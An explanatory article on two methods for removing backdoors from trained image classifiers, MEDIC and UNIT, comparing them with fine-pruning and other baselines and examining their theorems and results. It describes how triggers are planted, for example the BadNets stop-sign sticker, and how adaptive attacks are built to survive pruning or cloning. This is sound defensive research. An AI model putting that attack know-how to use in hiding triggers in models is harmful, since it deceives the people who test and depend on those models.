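# MEDIC and UNIT: two methods for removing backdoors from neural networks, co-authored by Guanhong Tao

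## What does it take to remove a backdoor from a trained model?

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into a neural network during training. The network works normally on ordinary inputs, but gives an answer of the attacker's choosing when an input carries the trigger, which is a particular pattern or transformation. MEDIC and UNIT both remove backdoors from image classifiers after training. *MEDIC* (Xu, Tao and colleagues, CVPR 2023) trains a fresh copy of the model that imitates only the neurons that matter for clean images. *UNIT* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2024) keeps the original model and caps how strongly each neuron can fire.

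Both papers came from Xiangyu Zhang's group at Purdue University. Qiuling Xu led the work on MEDIC, with Guanhong Tao as second author. Siyuan Cheng and Guangyu Shen led UNIT as equal contributors, and Tao was fourth of its eight authors. Tao is now at the University of Utah, according to his entry in the computer-science bibliography dblp (*Guanhong Tao 0001*). In his Future of Life Institute profile, Tao says he works on AI security because AI is entering critical systems, and people need to verify those systems, as they do conventional software, to prevent malicious manipulation and catastrophic consequences.

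### A sticker on a stop sign

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) worked with a network that finds traffic signs in photographs taken from a car and classifies them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. They copied some training images, pasted a yellow square the size of a Post-it note onto the stop signs, relabelled those signs as speed limits, and trained the network on the originals and the altered copies together. The network then classified 90.3% of stop signs with the square as speed limits. Its average accuracy on ordinary images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained only on unaltered images, so a customer who tested it on ordinary photographs would have found nothing wrong. The researchers also stuck a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence.

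Backdoor researchers use the same two measures. Clean accuracy is the share of test images without a trigger that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images with the trigger that the model assigns to the attacker's target class. A removal method should push the ASR towards zero while leaving clean accuracy unchanged. Achieving only one of these is trivial, since leaving the model untouched preserves its clean accuracy and randomizing its weights removes the backdoor.

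Besides a sticker, a trigger can be a wave pattern over the whole image, the reflection of another picture, an Instagram filter or a slight warping, all of which Xu and colleagues tested. Some attacks also keep the labels correct, so anyone who inspects them finds no errors. In one of these clean-label attacks, the attacker perturbs images of the target class until a classifier gets them wrong, then adds the trigger, which becomes an easy cue for the class.

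### What the defender has to work with

In both papers, the defender receives a trained model from an untrusted source who may have controlled every part of its training. She has a small set of clean images, usually 5% of the training data, and knows nothing about the trigger. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Selective Amnesia*, argue that having clean data is realistic because people who use a model tend to keep some for testing it. They also make the stronger assumption that these images come from the same distribution as the images the model will classify in use.

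A backdoor removal method has to preserve what the suspect model learned from data the defender does not have, because a new model trained only on the defender's clean data can be much less accurate. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, trained new networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. With 2,500 clean images, 5% of the training set, a new network reached 50% clean accuracy, compared with 88% for an untampered network trained on the full set. On SVHN, a set of digit images, the gap was narrower, 87% against 96%.

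Removing a backdoor means changing the model so that the trigger stops working. A defender can do this without first establishing that the model has a backdoor. Detection methods check whether a model contains a backdoor, or whether an image carries a trigger, without changing the model.

### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning

The obvious repair is plain fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on the defence set with the correct labels. Zhu and colleagues point out that a well-trained model already classifies those images correctly, so the loss is small and the weights barely change. A higher learning rate changes them more, but it can also reduce accuracy on clean images. In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) doubled the rate in tests with 500 clean images, and the average drop in clean accuracy also doubled, from 3.5 to 7.0 percentage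 points.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, started from the neurons instead. A neuron takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, its bias. In most layers of the networks they studied, it outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. This output is the neuron's activation, and a neuron with zero activation is dormant. In the last convolutional layer of a backdoored traffic-sign network, Gu and colleagues had already found neurons that were active only when the sticker was present. If a backdoor uses neurons that stay dormant on clean images, a defender can find those neurons without seeing the trigger.

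Fine-pruning does this in four steps:

1. Run the defence set through the model and record the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer.
2. Delete the neuron with the lowest average, then the next lowest, and so on, measuring clean accuracy after each deletion.
3. Stop when clean accuracy has fallen by more than a set amount.
4. Fine-tune what remains on the defence set.

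The deletions tend to run through three phases. The defender first deletes neurons that no input activates, which changes nothing. She then deletes neurons that only the trigger activates, and the ASR collapses while clean accuracy holds. When she reaches neurons that the network uses to classify clean images, accuracy drops and she stops. In the face, speech and traffic-sign networks that Liu and colleagues tested, the ASR collapsed after they had deleted between 68% and 82% of the layer's neurons. The defender can't measure the ASR without the trigger, so she has to trust that she will delete the backdoor neurons before the useful ones.

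Pruning mostly worked against ordinary attacks. On its own, with a tolerance of 4 points of clean accuracy, it cut the ASR from 99% to 0% on faces, from 77% to 13% on speech and from 98% to 35% on traffic signs. The same researchers then defeated pruning with an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the defence. The attacker first trains the network on clean data and deletes the dormant neurons. She then trains the smaller network on poisoned data, which forces the clean task and the backdoor to use the same neurons. Finally, she puts the deleted neurons back, with their biases lowered so that they stay dormant.

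A defender who prunes this model removes decoys. On the face network, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the attack success rate (ASR) came down. On the speech network, reducing the ASR to the earlier 13% lowered accuracy by 55 points.

Fine-tuning alone fails for a different reason. Gradient descent changes the weights only of neurons that at least one training image activates, so a backdoor in dormant neurons survives untouched. The case for combining the two is that each reaches what the other misses. Pruning deletes a backdoor that sits in dormant neurons, and fine-tuning then repairs the lost accuracy. If the attacker has moved the backdoor into neurons that clean images activate, fine-tuning can alter them. Liu and colleagues measured these attack success rates:

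| Network | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Face | pruning-aware | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Speech | pruning-aware | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | pruning-aware | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

Fine-pruning never lowered clean accuracy by more than 0.2 points in these tests. The traffic-sign figures stay high partly because that test counts any misreading of a stickered sign as a success for the attacker. The speech results fit the explanation less well. Under the pruning-aware attack, the backdoor shares its neurons with the clean task, so fine-tuning alone should have removed it, but the ASR was still 52% afterward. Evidently, training on clean inputs can leave a backdoor in place even when those inputs activate its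 neurons. Fine-pruning was proposed without a guarantee that it would remove every backdoor. The attacker chooses the weights from which fine-tuning starts, and may be able to choose them so that further training on clean data changes them only slightly and leaves the backdoor intact.

### The other baselines

Later methods vary retraining and deletion. *Neural Attention Distillation* (Li, Lyu and colleagues, 2021) presents a method, NAD, that fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model and uses the copy as a teacher for the original. NAD then trains the original on the defence set and penalises differences between its attention map and the teacher's. An attention map summarises how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image. As Xu and colleagues note, the result depends on how well the copy was fine-tuned.

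Wu and Wang's adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) tests neurons for sensitivity, whereas fine-pruning tests them for dormancy. Wu and Wang scaled each neuron's weights and bias up or down by a small fraction, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. Backdoored models then began to predict the attacker's target class without the trigger. ANP removes the neurons most sensitive to such changes and does no fine-tuning afterwards.

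Four more methods appear as baselines in one or both papers:

- Mode connectivity repair (MCR), from Zhao and colleagues, fine-tunes the suspect model, trains a curve through the space of possible weights that joins the two versions, and takes a model from a point along that curve.
- Neural Cleanse, from Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse*, searches for an unusually small pattern that sends any image to one class, and then trains the model to classify images correctly with that pattern on them.
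- I-BAU, from Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, looks for the one bounded change to the pixels that causes the most error across all the clean images, and adjusts the weights to reduce that worst case, taking into account that the worst change shifts as the weights do.
- SEAM, from Zhu and colleagues, trains the model on deliberately wrong, random labels until it loses both the clean task and the backdoor, and then on correct labels, which bring back only the clean task.

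### When one neuron does both jobs

With pruning, the defender must either keep or delete each neuron. Suppose a neuron helps to recognise stop signs and also responds to the sticker. Deleting it lowers accuracy on clean inputs, but keeping it preserves part of the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues call these hybrid neurons, and MEDIC and UNIT are both attempts to deal with them.

The pruning-aware attack is the best evidence that such neurons can exist, because the attacker creates the overlap on purpose. It is harder to say how often the overlap arises without being forced. Li and colleagues found that fine-pruning left an average ASR of 67% across six attacks on a small network, and speculated that its last convolutional layer had too few neurons to keep the two functions apart. Cheng and colleagues applied a recent pruning method, reconstructive neuron pruning, to a model with a reflection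 backdoor and gradually raised the share of neurons it deleted. Clean accuracy and ASR fell together, with no stage at which only ASR fell. Shared neurons would produce that pattern, but so would a pruning rule that ranked the neurons badly, and testing one attack with one pruning method cannot distinguish the two explanations.

Retraining is more selective, since it can change part of what a neuron does. But the defence set contains no triggers, so plain fine-tuning gets no signal about which part to change.

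The overlap also differs from image to image. In an example from Xu and colleagues, a backdoored model classifies a right-turn sign as a stop sign when a yellow polygon is added to the sign. The neurons that respond to the polygon contribute little when the model classifies the clean version of that sign, but some of them may matter for another clean image. A fixed list of neurons to delete will be wrong for some images, so MEDIC selects the neurons its copy must match separately for each image.

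UNIT exploits a different property, which Liu and colleagues noted in 2018. These neurons have no upper limit on their activation, so a backdoor can depend on how strongly neurons fire as well as on which ones fire. If the trigger pushes a shared neuron's activation well above the range that clean images produce, a defender can cap the activation and keep the neuron.

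## How does MEDIC remove a backdoor by training a copy?

MEDIC leaves the backdoored model unchanged and trains a second network. This copy has the same structure but starts from random weights, so at first it has no backdoor but also can't classify anything. The defence set is too small to train an accurate classifier from labels alone, so Xu and colleagues train the copy to match the backdoored model's internal activations as well as the correct labels. They call this process cloning.

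Activations carry far more information than labels. A CIFAR-10 photograph has one label but produces thousands of activations in the old model. The copy can learn from each of them because the two networks have the same structure, so every neuron in one has a counterpart in the other. Ordinary knowledge distillation, which trains a new model on an old model's outputs, uses only ten class scores per image.

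A copy that matches the original model too closely inherits the backdoor, even if no training image contains a trigger. Each activation the copy has to match restricts its possible weights. With enough restrictions, its weights end up close to the original ones, which respond to the trigger. *BeDKD* (2025), a paper on another distillation-based defence, also describes how a new model can learn the backdoor from a poisoned teacher along with the clean task. MEDIC therefore has to copy enough to restore clean accuracy without also copying the backdoor.

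### The training loop

1. The defender creates a network with the same structure as the suspect model and gives it random weights.
2. She runs the defence set through the suspect model and records each neuron's average activation, μ, and its standard deviation, σ.
3. She takes a batch of clean images and calculates an importance weight for every neuron on every image. The weight sets how closely the copy has to match that neuron on that image.
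4. She updates the copy to reduce both its classification errors and its weighted mismatch with the suspect model.
5. She continues with further batches until she has gone through the defence set 60 times.

Xu and colleagues treat each position in a convolutional layer's output as a separate neuron, and they match the outputs of all convolutional, normalisation and fully connected layers. For an image x, the weighted mismatch is the cloning loss:

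cloning loss = Σᵢ wᵢ(x) · ((aᵢ(x) − cᵢ(x)) / σᵢ)²

Here aᵢ(x) is the activation of neuron i in the backdoored model, cᵢ(x) is the activation of its counterpart in the copy, and wᵢ(x) is the importance weight. Dividing by σᵢ puts all neurons on a common scale, so that layers with large activations don't dominate the sum.

The copy also has to classify the defence set correctly, so training minimises a total of two terms:

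total loss = classification loss + λ · cloning loss

The classification loss is cross-entropy, the usual penalty for giving the correct class a low probability. Xu and colleagues set λ to 10, so the cloning loss has a large weight.

### Which neurons count as important

A neuron gets a high importance weight for an image if its activation is unusual for that neuron and if it also has a large influence on the classification. MEDIC calculates both from the backdoored model. For the activation criterion, it measures how many standard deviations the neuron is from its average:

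dᵢ(x) = |aᵢ(x) − μᵢ| / σᵢ

An unusually quiet neuron therefore counts as much as an unusually active one. The impact criterion uses the gradient of the classification loss ℓ, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the neuron's activation changes:

gᵢ(x) = σᵢ · ∂ℓ/∂aᵢ(x)

Multiplying by σᵢ gives the change in loss per standard deviation, which makes neurons in different layers comparable. A softmax function then turns each set of scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

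activation weight of neuron i = exp(τ·dᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τ·dⱼ)

impact weight of neuron i = exp(τ·gᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(τ·gⱼ)

MEDIC multiplies the scores by τ before applying softmax, so a higher τ concentrates the weight on the neurons with the highest scores. At τ = 0, all neurons count equally. Xu and colleagues call τ the temperature, but most uses of softmax divide the scores by the temperature, so raising it has the opposite effect and spreads the weight more evenly.

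The importance weight is the geometric mean of the two:

wᵢ(x) = √(activation weight × impact weight)

It works as a soft "and", because a low value on either criterion pulls the result down.

Xu and colleagues describe the impact criterion as the magnitude of the gradient, but their equation for it has no absolute value, whereas their equation for the activation criterion does. If raising a neuron's activation makes the correct class more likely, it lowers the loss, so the neuron's gradient is negative. As printed, the equation would give that neuron a low weight, although the copy needs it to classify the image. The following example uses the magnitude because that fits the method's purpose.

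Suppose a network has three neurons and τ = 2:

| Neuron | Deviation (d) | Impact (g) | Activation weight | Impact weight | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.493 | 0.485 | 0.49 |
| B | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.493 | 0.030 | 0.12 |
| C | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.013 | 0.485 | 0.08 |

Only neuron A is both unusually active and influential, so a mismatch in A adds about four times as much to the cloning loss as the same mismatch in B, and six times as much as in C. If the defender raises τ to 5, A's weight stays at about 0.50, while B's falls to 0.015 and C's to 0.006. Training then does little to make the copy match the original on B or C.

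A neuron that serves only the backdoor may well get a low weight on a clean image, even if the attacker has given it a strong influence on the output, because it stays near its usual activation without the trigger. A neuron that serves both the backdoor and the clean task gets a high weight on the clean images where it matters, and the copy learns how it behaves on those images. The training images contain no triggers, so the copy isn't trained to reproduce the neuron's response to one.

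### Why start from random weights?

Selective copying would do almost nothing if the copy started from the original model's weights. The copy's activations would already match the original's, so the cloning loss would be zero, and the copy would already classify most of the defence set correctly. Neurons with low importance weights would therefore keep their old behaviour, including the backdoor.

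Plain fine-tuning starts from the old weights. Wei, Liu and Zha (2025), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, investigated where it gets stuck. They fine-tuned models containing four different backdoors, using all the available clean data so that a shortage of images couldn't explain a failure. They then measured the models' behaviour at points along the straight line from the original weights to the fine-tuned ones, and for the same distance beyond.

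For three of the four backdoors (all but BadNets, the sticker attack), fine-tuning improved the loss on clean images, but the model still gave the attacker's answer to images with the trigger. When the researchers moved the weights further in the same direction, the ASR dropped considerably and the clean loss hardly changed. Fine-tuning had moved the weights in the right direction but stopped too early, in a region around the original weights where the model does both tasks well. It stopped there because it minimises only the clean loss, which hardly changes further on.

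How often this happens is less clear. In the main comparison by Wei and colleagues, which used a defence set of 5% of the training data, fine-tuning left the three stubborn backdoors with attack success rates of 2%, 17% and 75%, so fine-tuning can escape the region in some settings.

The removal method built on this finding gives better evidence that distance matters. It pushes some of the weights as far as it can from their starting values while keeping the clean loss low. Across seven backdoors on CIFAR-10, it left an average ASR of 0.5%, compared with 39% for fine-tuning, with almost the same clean accuracy. *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024) reports that existing removal methods can reach a low ASR while leaving the weights close to the backdoored ones, and that these repairs are not robust.

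Wei and colleagues warn that moving a model far from its old weights may make it overfit the small defence set, so they move only a subset of the weights. The risk is most severe for MEDIC, which discards all of the old weights and relies on cloning to recover what they contained.

Research on language models also supports training the copy from random weights. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, trained one model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained two further models to imitate the English-only model, one starting from the bilingual model's weights and the other from random weights. Both came to match its outputs almost perfectly, but the one that started from the bilingual weights kept an ability in Korean that its outputs no longer revealed. When the researchers trained both on Korean, that model learned it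 quickly, while the one that started from random weights learned about as slowly as the English-only model.

This parallel is only partial. The teacher in that experiment had never learned Korean, but MEDIC's teacher still contains the backdoor, so the copy can learn it during cloning.

### What the theorems prove

Xu and colleagues also analyse cloning mathematically. Their first two theorems concern clean accuracy and use a network with two layers. They start from a standard bound on how much worse a new model does than the old one on unseen images. With probability at least 1 − δ,

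extra loss on unseen images ≤ extra loss on the defence set + 2R + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of images in the defence set. R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions that training could produce would fit random noise. The extra loss on the defence set is close to zero in practice, because a network can easily fit so few images, and the last term depends only on n and δ. The comparison between methods therefore comes down to R.

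Theorem 1 shows that, for distillation, R is at most P, which depends on how far the new model's class scores can differ from the old model's. Theorem 2 shows that, for cloning, R is at most the smaller of P and a second quantity, Q, which depends partly on how far the hidden activations can differ. Cloning's bound is therefore never larger than distillation's, as long as both methods match the class scores equally well.

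The two theorems give upper limits on error, and a method with a lower limit can still have a higher error. If one method's error is at most 10% and another's is at most 15%, the actual errors could be 9% and 3%. The direct evidence that cloning preserves accuracy better comes from an experiment on a CIFAR-10 model with a clean-label backdoor. Cloning lost almost no clean accuracy, while distillation and training from scratch lost noticeably more. Neither theorem covers triggers or importance weights.

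Theorem 3 covers backdoors in a model whose last hidden layer has two neurons, with activations z₁ and z₂. The model classifies an image as positive or negative by the sign of w₁z₁ + w₂z₂. On clean images, both activations have the same sign as the correct class, but z₁ has a magnitude between 0.1 and 1, while z₂ has a magnitude of at most 0.1. The attacker wants to turn positive answers into negative ones, using a trigger that sets one activation to a positive constant. The attack works only if the trigger sets z₂ and w₂ is negative.

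If w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −0.5, a clean image with activations z₁ = 0.3 and z₂ = 0.05 scores 0.275, so the model correctly picks the positive class. A trigger that sets z₂ to 1 changes the score to −0.2, and the model picks the negative class.

Fine-tuning starts with the negative w₂ and may not change it enough. In a copy that starts with both weights at zero, the classification loss makes w₂ positive because z₂ has the same sign as the correct class, and the trigger stops working. The cloning loss can pull w₂ towards the original model's negative value, so the theorem guarantees removal only if λ is below a limit.

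In this proof, training the copy from scratch removes the backdoor, and cloning is a disturbance that has to stay small. Training on clean labels without cloning would also remove the backdoor. Defenders need to know whether cloning strong enough to restore a real network's accuracy also restores its backdoor, which can't be answered with a two-neuron model.

The theorem doesn't justify the λ of 10 used in the experiments either. Its limit on λ shrinks as the copy fits more of the clean images. As printed, the limit is negative because the formula divides by the old w₂, though Xu and colleagues presumably meant to divide by its absolute value. They add that the importance weights would correctly favour z₁ over z₂ in this model, but the cloning loss in the theorem doesn't include those weights.

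### Testing the parts separately

In experiments on real networks, Xu and colleagues found that copying all neurons equally, without the importance weights, reduced the average attack success rate (ASR) only to 36%. With the weights, it fell to 8.5%. Training a copy from scratch is therefore not enough, since copying all neurons equally also copies part of the backdoor. Raising τ from 0 to 5 reduced the ASR by up to 70 percentage points and clean accuracy by at most 4 points.

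A larger λ has the opposite effect. In tests with the clean-label attack, it raised clean accuracy but also the ASR. Raising λ and τ together gave better results on both measures, which suggests that copying a few neurons strictly is better than copying many loosely.

A defender can measure how much clean accuracy she loses by raising τ, but not how much the ASR falls. Xu and colleagues set τ so that MEDIC's clean accuracy was similar to that of the methods they compared it with. The instructions they published with their code use τ = 5 for the clean-label attack.

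The best value of τ also depends on the network. Xu and colleagues tried MEDIC on three architectures with a BadNets backdoor and got the ASR below 5% on each, but clean accuracy fell faster on the compact MobileNet as τ increased. On VGG, they had to remove the dropout layers, which randomly switch off neurons during training, because these made cloning harder to optimise. BadNets is one of the easier backdoors, and plain fine-tuning removed it in their main tests, so these results are weak evidence of how well MEDIC removes harder backdoors on other architectures.

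They also tested the two importance criteria separately on the clean-label attack, with τ from 1 to 7. One criterion alone failed to remove the backdoor, the other did much better, and the combination gave the best trade-off between clean accuracy and ASR. They are inconsistent about which one failed. They name the impact criterion, but explain the failure by saying that clean and backdoor features are active at the same time, which would be a weakness of the activation criterion. The results support combining the criteria either way, but they come from a single attack.

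### Attacks designed to survive cloning

MEDIC assumes that the backdoor differs from what the network does on clean images, so an attacker could try to make the two more alike. Xu and colleagues tested three adaptive attacks of this kind on CIFAR-10. The table also gives the lowest ASR that any of the other removal methods achieved:

| Attack | ASR before removal | ASR after MEDIC | Lowest ASR with another method | Clean accuracy before and after MEDIC |
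|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger made of ordinary objects from existing classes | 79.3% | 7.1% | 9.4% (MCR) | 83.0%, 79.7% |
| Trigger optimised to increase the cloning loss | 98.5% | 4.3% | 24.4% (ANP) | 85.9%, 84.2% |
| Model trained to give triggered and clean images similar activations | 97.3% | 2.7% | 68.9% (ANP) | 86.9%, 84.7% |

The ordinary objects are features that MEDIC would normally copy. Xu and colleagues explain that the ASR is low because these features don't matter for recognising the target class, so the copy doesn't learn to connect them with it. The optimised trigger strongly activates important neurons. But those neurons never respond to a trigger on the clean images, so the copy only learns how their normal behaviour relates to the output.

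MEDIC's advantage is small on the first attack, where mode connectivity repair came within about two points of it, and large on the other two. Only the second attack targets the cloning loss; the first and third come from earlier work unrelated to MEDIC. In the second attack, the attacker optimises the trigger but doesn't simulate the whole cloning process while training the backdoored model. In the pruning-aware attack, the attacker did run the pruning before training in the backdoor.

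## How does UNIT remove a backdoor by capping activations?

UNIT leaves the backdoored model's weights unchanged and gives each neuron an activation bound. If an image would push a neuron above its bound, the neuron outputs the bound instead. The method depends on the trigger driving some neurons well above the values they reach on clean images.

### Why triggers produce large activations

Cheng and colleagues looked for this effect in one clean and eleven backdoored ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. They used SHAP, a tool that estimates how much each part of a network contributes to its output, to pick the 1% of neurons in the twelfth layer that mattered most for images with the trigger. They then compared those neurons' activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered images. In the clean model, where a BadNets sticker served as a dummy trigger, the two groups of activations were indistinguishable.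 In the backdoored models, the triggered images produced much larger activations.

Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) had already reported in *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* that successful attacks change the distribution of activations inside a network. A defender can't use either finding alone to decide which neurons to treat. Cheng and colleagues needed triggered images to choose their neurons, and a defender has none, so UNIT bounds the activation of every neuron.

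*MM-BD* (2022), a paper on detecting backdoors, offers an explanation for the large activations. Images in a natural class vary a lot. Photos of birds, for example, show many species from many angles. A trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, so the network overfits to it. The trigger also has to outweigh everything in the image that points to the true class.

A linear classifier shows how strong this makes the trigger. Suppose the classifier gives class c the score w_c·x, and the labelled class of every training image wins by a margin of at least τ. For a clean image x of class s, and for the same image with a trigger v added and the label changed to the target class t:

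w_s·x − w_t·x ≥ τ

w_t·(x + v) − w_s·(x + v) ≥ τ

Adding the two lines gives w_t·v − w_s·v ≥ 2τ, so the trigger alone must favour the target class by at least twice the minimum margin of an ordinary image. In a deep network, that advantage could come from a few neurons with very large activations or from many neurons with slightly raised ones. Bounds can stop the first kind of backdoor much more easily than the second.

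### Why one rule for all neurons fails

The simplest approach is to measure the mean and standard deviation of each neuron's activation on clean images, then cap the activation at a fixed number of standard deviations above the mean. Cheng and colleagues tried this on DFST, an attack whose trigger makes a photograph look sunlit. The attack success rate (ASR) was 99.8% before any repair.

| Bounds | Clean accuracy | ASR |
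|---|---|---|
| Mean + 3.5 standard deviations | 90% | 20% |
| Mean + 1.5 standard deviations | 40% | 4% |
| UNIT's separate bounds | 91.6% | 4.0% |

UNIT searches for a separate bound for each neuron. Some neurons need their full range to classify clean images, so a strict cut-off on every neuron would reduce accuracy on those images, but a loose one would let the backdoor keep working through other neurons.

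### How UNIT sets the bounds

1. The defender splits the defence set 4:1. With 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, she uses 2,000 to adjust the bounds and 500 to check accuracy.
2. She sets each starting bound at the neuron's mean activation plus four standard deviations, and measures the original model's accuracy on the 500 validation images.
3. She calculates a loss on the other 2,000 images and adjusts the bounds by gradient descent. The model's weights stay fixed.
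4. She measures validation accuracy with the new bounds. If it has dropped by more than a permitted amount, ε, she halves α, the coefficient that controls how hard the loss pushes the bounds down. Otherwise she doubles α.
5. She saves the new bounds if accuracy is within the limit and their sum is the smallest so far.
6. She repeats steps 3 to 5, typically 50 times in all, and installs the last bounds she saved.

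The loss has two terms:

loss = cross-entropy + α · Σᵢ |bᵢ|

Here bᵢ is the bound of neuron i, and the sum is the L1 norm of the bounds. Cheng and colleagues start α at 0.001 and set ε to 2 percentage points.

The second term pushes every bound down equally. The first term affects a bound only if some clean image's activation exceeds it, because otherwise moving the bound slightly changes no output. A bound far above the clean range therefore keeps falling until it begins to cut clean activations. It settles where lowering it further would increase the classification loss by more than it would reduce the second term. Neurons end up with different bounds, although the defender never learns which neurons carry the backdoor.

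How far the bounds can fall depends on how many updates each step contains. UNIT uses the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, which moves a bound by about 0.001 per update. The printed algorithm makes one update per step, so 50 steps would lower a bound by only about 0.05. The instructions published with the code specify batches of 128 images. If the code makes one update per batch, each step contains 16 updates, and 50 steps could lower a bound by about 0.8. The instructions don't define a step, but 16 updates per step fits the DFST result better. If the bounds moved by only 0.05, many would stay close to four standard deviations above the mean, and even the tighter uniform rule of 3.5 left an ASR of 20%.

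The code also defaults to 300 steps and a permitted drop of 3 points, so running it unchanged doesn't reproduce the settings in the paper. The number of steps may not matter much for easier backdoors. On a model with a blended trigger, 10 steps reduced the ASR from 100% to 5.5%, and 50 steps reduced it to 4.9%.

### A worked example

Suppose a neuron's activation on clean images has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Its starting bound is 0.5 + 4 × 0.25 = 1.5. The search then lowers it to, say, 1.1.

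| Image | Original activation | After pruning | Bound at 1.5 | Bound at 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical clean image | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Clean image with a strong response | 1.3 | 0 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Triggered image | 4.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

Pruning sets the neuron to zero for every image. The starting bound leaves both clean activations unchanged and cuts the triggered one by more than half. Tightening the bound reduces the triggered activation further, but also slightly reduces the stronger clean one.

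A capped neuron still responds to the trigger, but only up to its bound. To remove the backdoor, the bounds on many neurons must together weaken the trigger's effect enough that it no longer outweighs the evidence for the true class.

### Are cloning and pruning too coarse?

Cheng and colleagues argue that pruning and cloning are both too coarse to handle hybrid neurons. They group cloning with fine-tuning and distillation, and say all three retrain the entire model without precise guidance and rely on it forgetting old behaviour as it learns.

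This criticism applies well to pruning but poorly to MEDIC. MEDIC's copy starts from random weights, so it has no backdoor to remove. MEDIC also addressed hybrid neurons a year before UNIT, using importance weights that vary by neuron and by image. This makes it finer-grained than UNIT, which applies the same bound to every image.

UNIT's advantage over MEDIC is that its bounds hold for every input, including triggered images that the defender has never seen. MEDIC's training doesn't directly prevent a copied neuron from responding to the trigger as the original did. Cheng and colleagues have no measurements to support this criticism of cloning, because they didn't run MEDIC in their experiments. However, UNIT can't stop a backdoor that works within the normal range of activations, whereas MEDIC's copy might fail to learn such a backdoor.

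### Earlier methods that clip activations

The idea of clipping activations at learned bounds is older than UNIT. *MM-BD* already included a removal method, MM-BM, that lowers the bounds as far as it can while preserving accuracy on clean images. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Activation Clipping for Universal Backdoor Mitigation and Test-Time Detection*, then developed a successor, MMAC. UNIT's reference list includes neither paper, although the methods are close:

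| | MM-BM | MMAC | UNIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preserves clean behaviour by | matching the original class scores | matching the original class scores | training on correct labels |
| Reduces | the bounds (L2 norm) | the largest classification margins | the bounds (L1 norm) |
| Starting bounds | well above typical clean activations | 1 | mean + 4 standard deviations |
| Checks accuracy on | the images used to set the bounds | the images used to set the bounds | separate validation images |

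MMAC differs most from the other two. For each class, it searches for artificial images that the model assigns to that class by the widest possible margin, then lowers the bounds to shrink those margins. Because it repeats the search as the bounds change, it took about 274 seconds on a ResNet-18, compared with 25 seconds for MM-BM.

In *Post-Training Overfitting Mitigation in DNN Classifiers*, Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2023) argue for matching class scores. They reason that a backdoor hardly affects the scores of clean images, so those scores are worth preserving, and that they carry more information than labels. MEDIC copies activations for a similar reason. Wang and colleagues switch to cross-entropy, the loss UNIT uses, only for ordinary overfitting, where the scores of clean images have to change. Cheng and colleagues didn't test UNIT with score matching, so it is unclear whether the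 choice of loss matters for bounds.

The earlier work also found that clipping handles one trigger badly, a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image that changes each pixel by at most 3 out of 255. With 20 clean images per class, MM-BM left this trigger's ASR above 99%. In later tests with 50 images per class, Wang and colleagues measured an average ASR of 82% for MM-BM and 26% for MMAC, with large differences between models. The chessboard raises activations only slightly above their clean levels, so bounds that let clean images through also let through most of the trigger's effect. UNIT's experiments don't include this trigger.

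Wang and colleagues reduced the chessboard's ASR to 0.5% by running each image through both the original and the clipped model. If the two models predict different classes, or the winning class's margin shrinks by an unusual amount, the user treats the image as triggered and rejects or reclassifies it. Otherwise, the user keeps the original model's prediction. A defender could combine UNIT with the same check, but would have to run two models.

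### Which design choices matter

The defender's main choice in UNIT is ε, the permitted drop in accuracy. Cheng and colleagues varied it on a model with a Trojan backdoor, an attack whose trigger strongly activates neurons that the attacker has selected:

| Permitted drop (points) | Clean accuracy | Actual drop (points) | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 94.7% | – | 100% |
| 0.01 | 94.1% | 0.7 | 4.0% |
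| 0.1 | 93.9% | 0.8 | 3.6% |
| 2 | 92.4% | 2.4 | 2.2% |
| 5 | 88.4% | 6.4 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 84.2% | 10.5 | 1.1% |

Most of the reduction in ASR lowers accuracy by less than one point, but removing the last few points of ASR requires a relatively large loss of accuracy. The actual drop in accuracy exceeded the permitted drop at every setting, because UNIT checks accuracy on the validation images and the table reports it on test images. Each of the 500 validation images accounts for 0.2 points of accuracy, so the two smallest settings both forbid any net loss on the validation set. The difference between their results is therefore probably random, which suggests that gaps of about half a point in ASR mean little.

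Cheng and colleagues also tested two changes to the method. One was to set activations above the bound to zero instead of cutting them down to it. The other was to apply bounds to only two layers. The table gives the remaining ASR:

| Attack | Clipping, all layers | Zeroing | Clipping, first two layers | Clipping, last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.8% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 1.4% |
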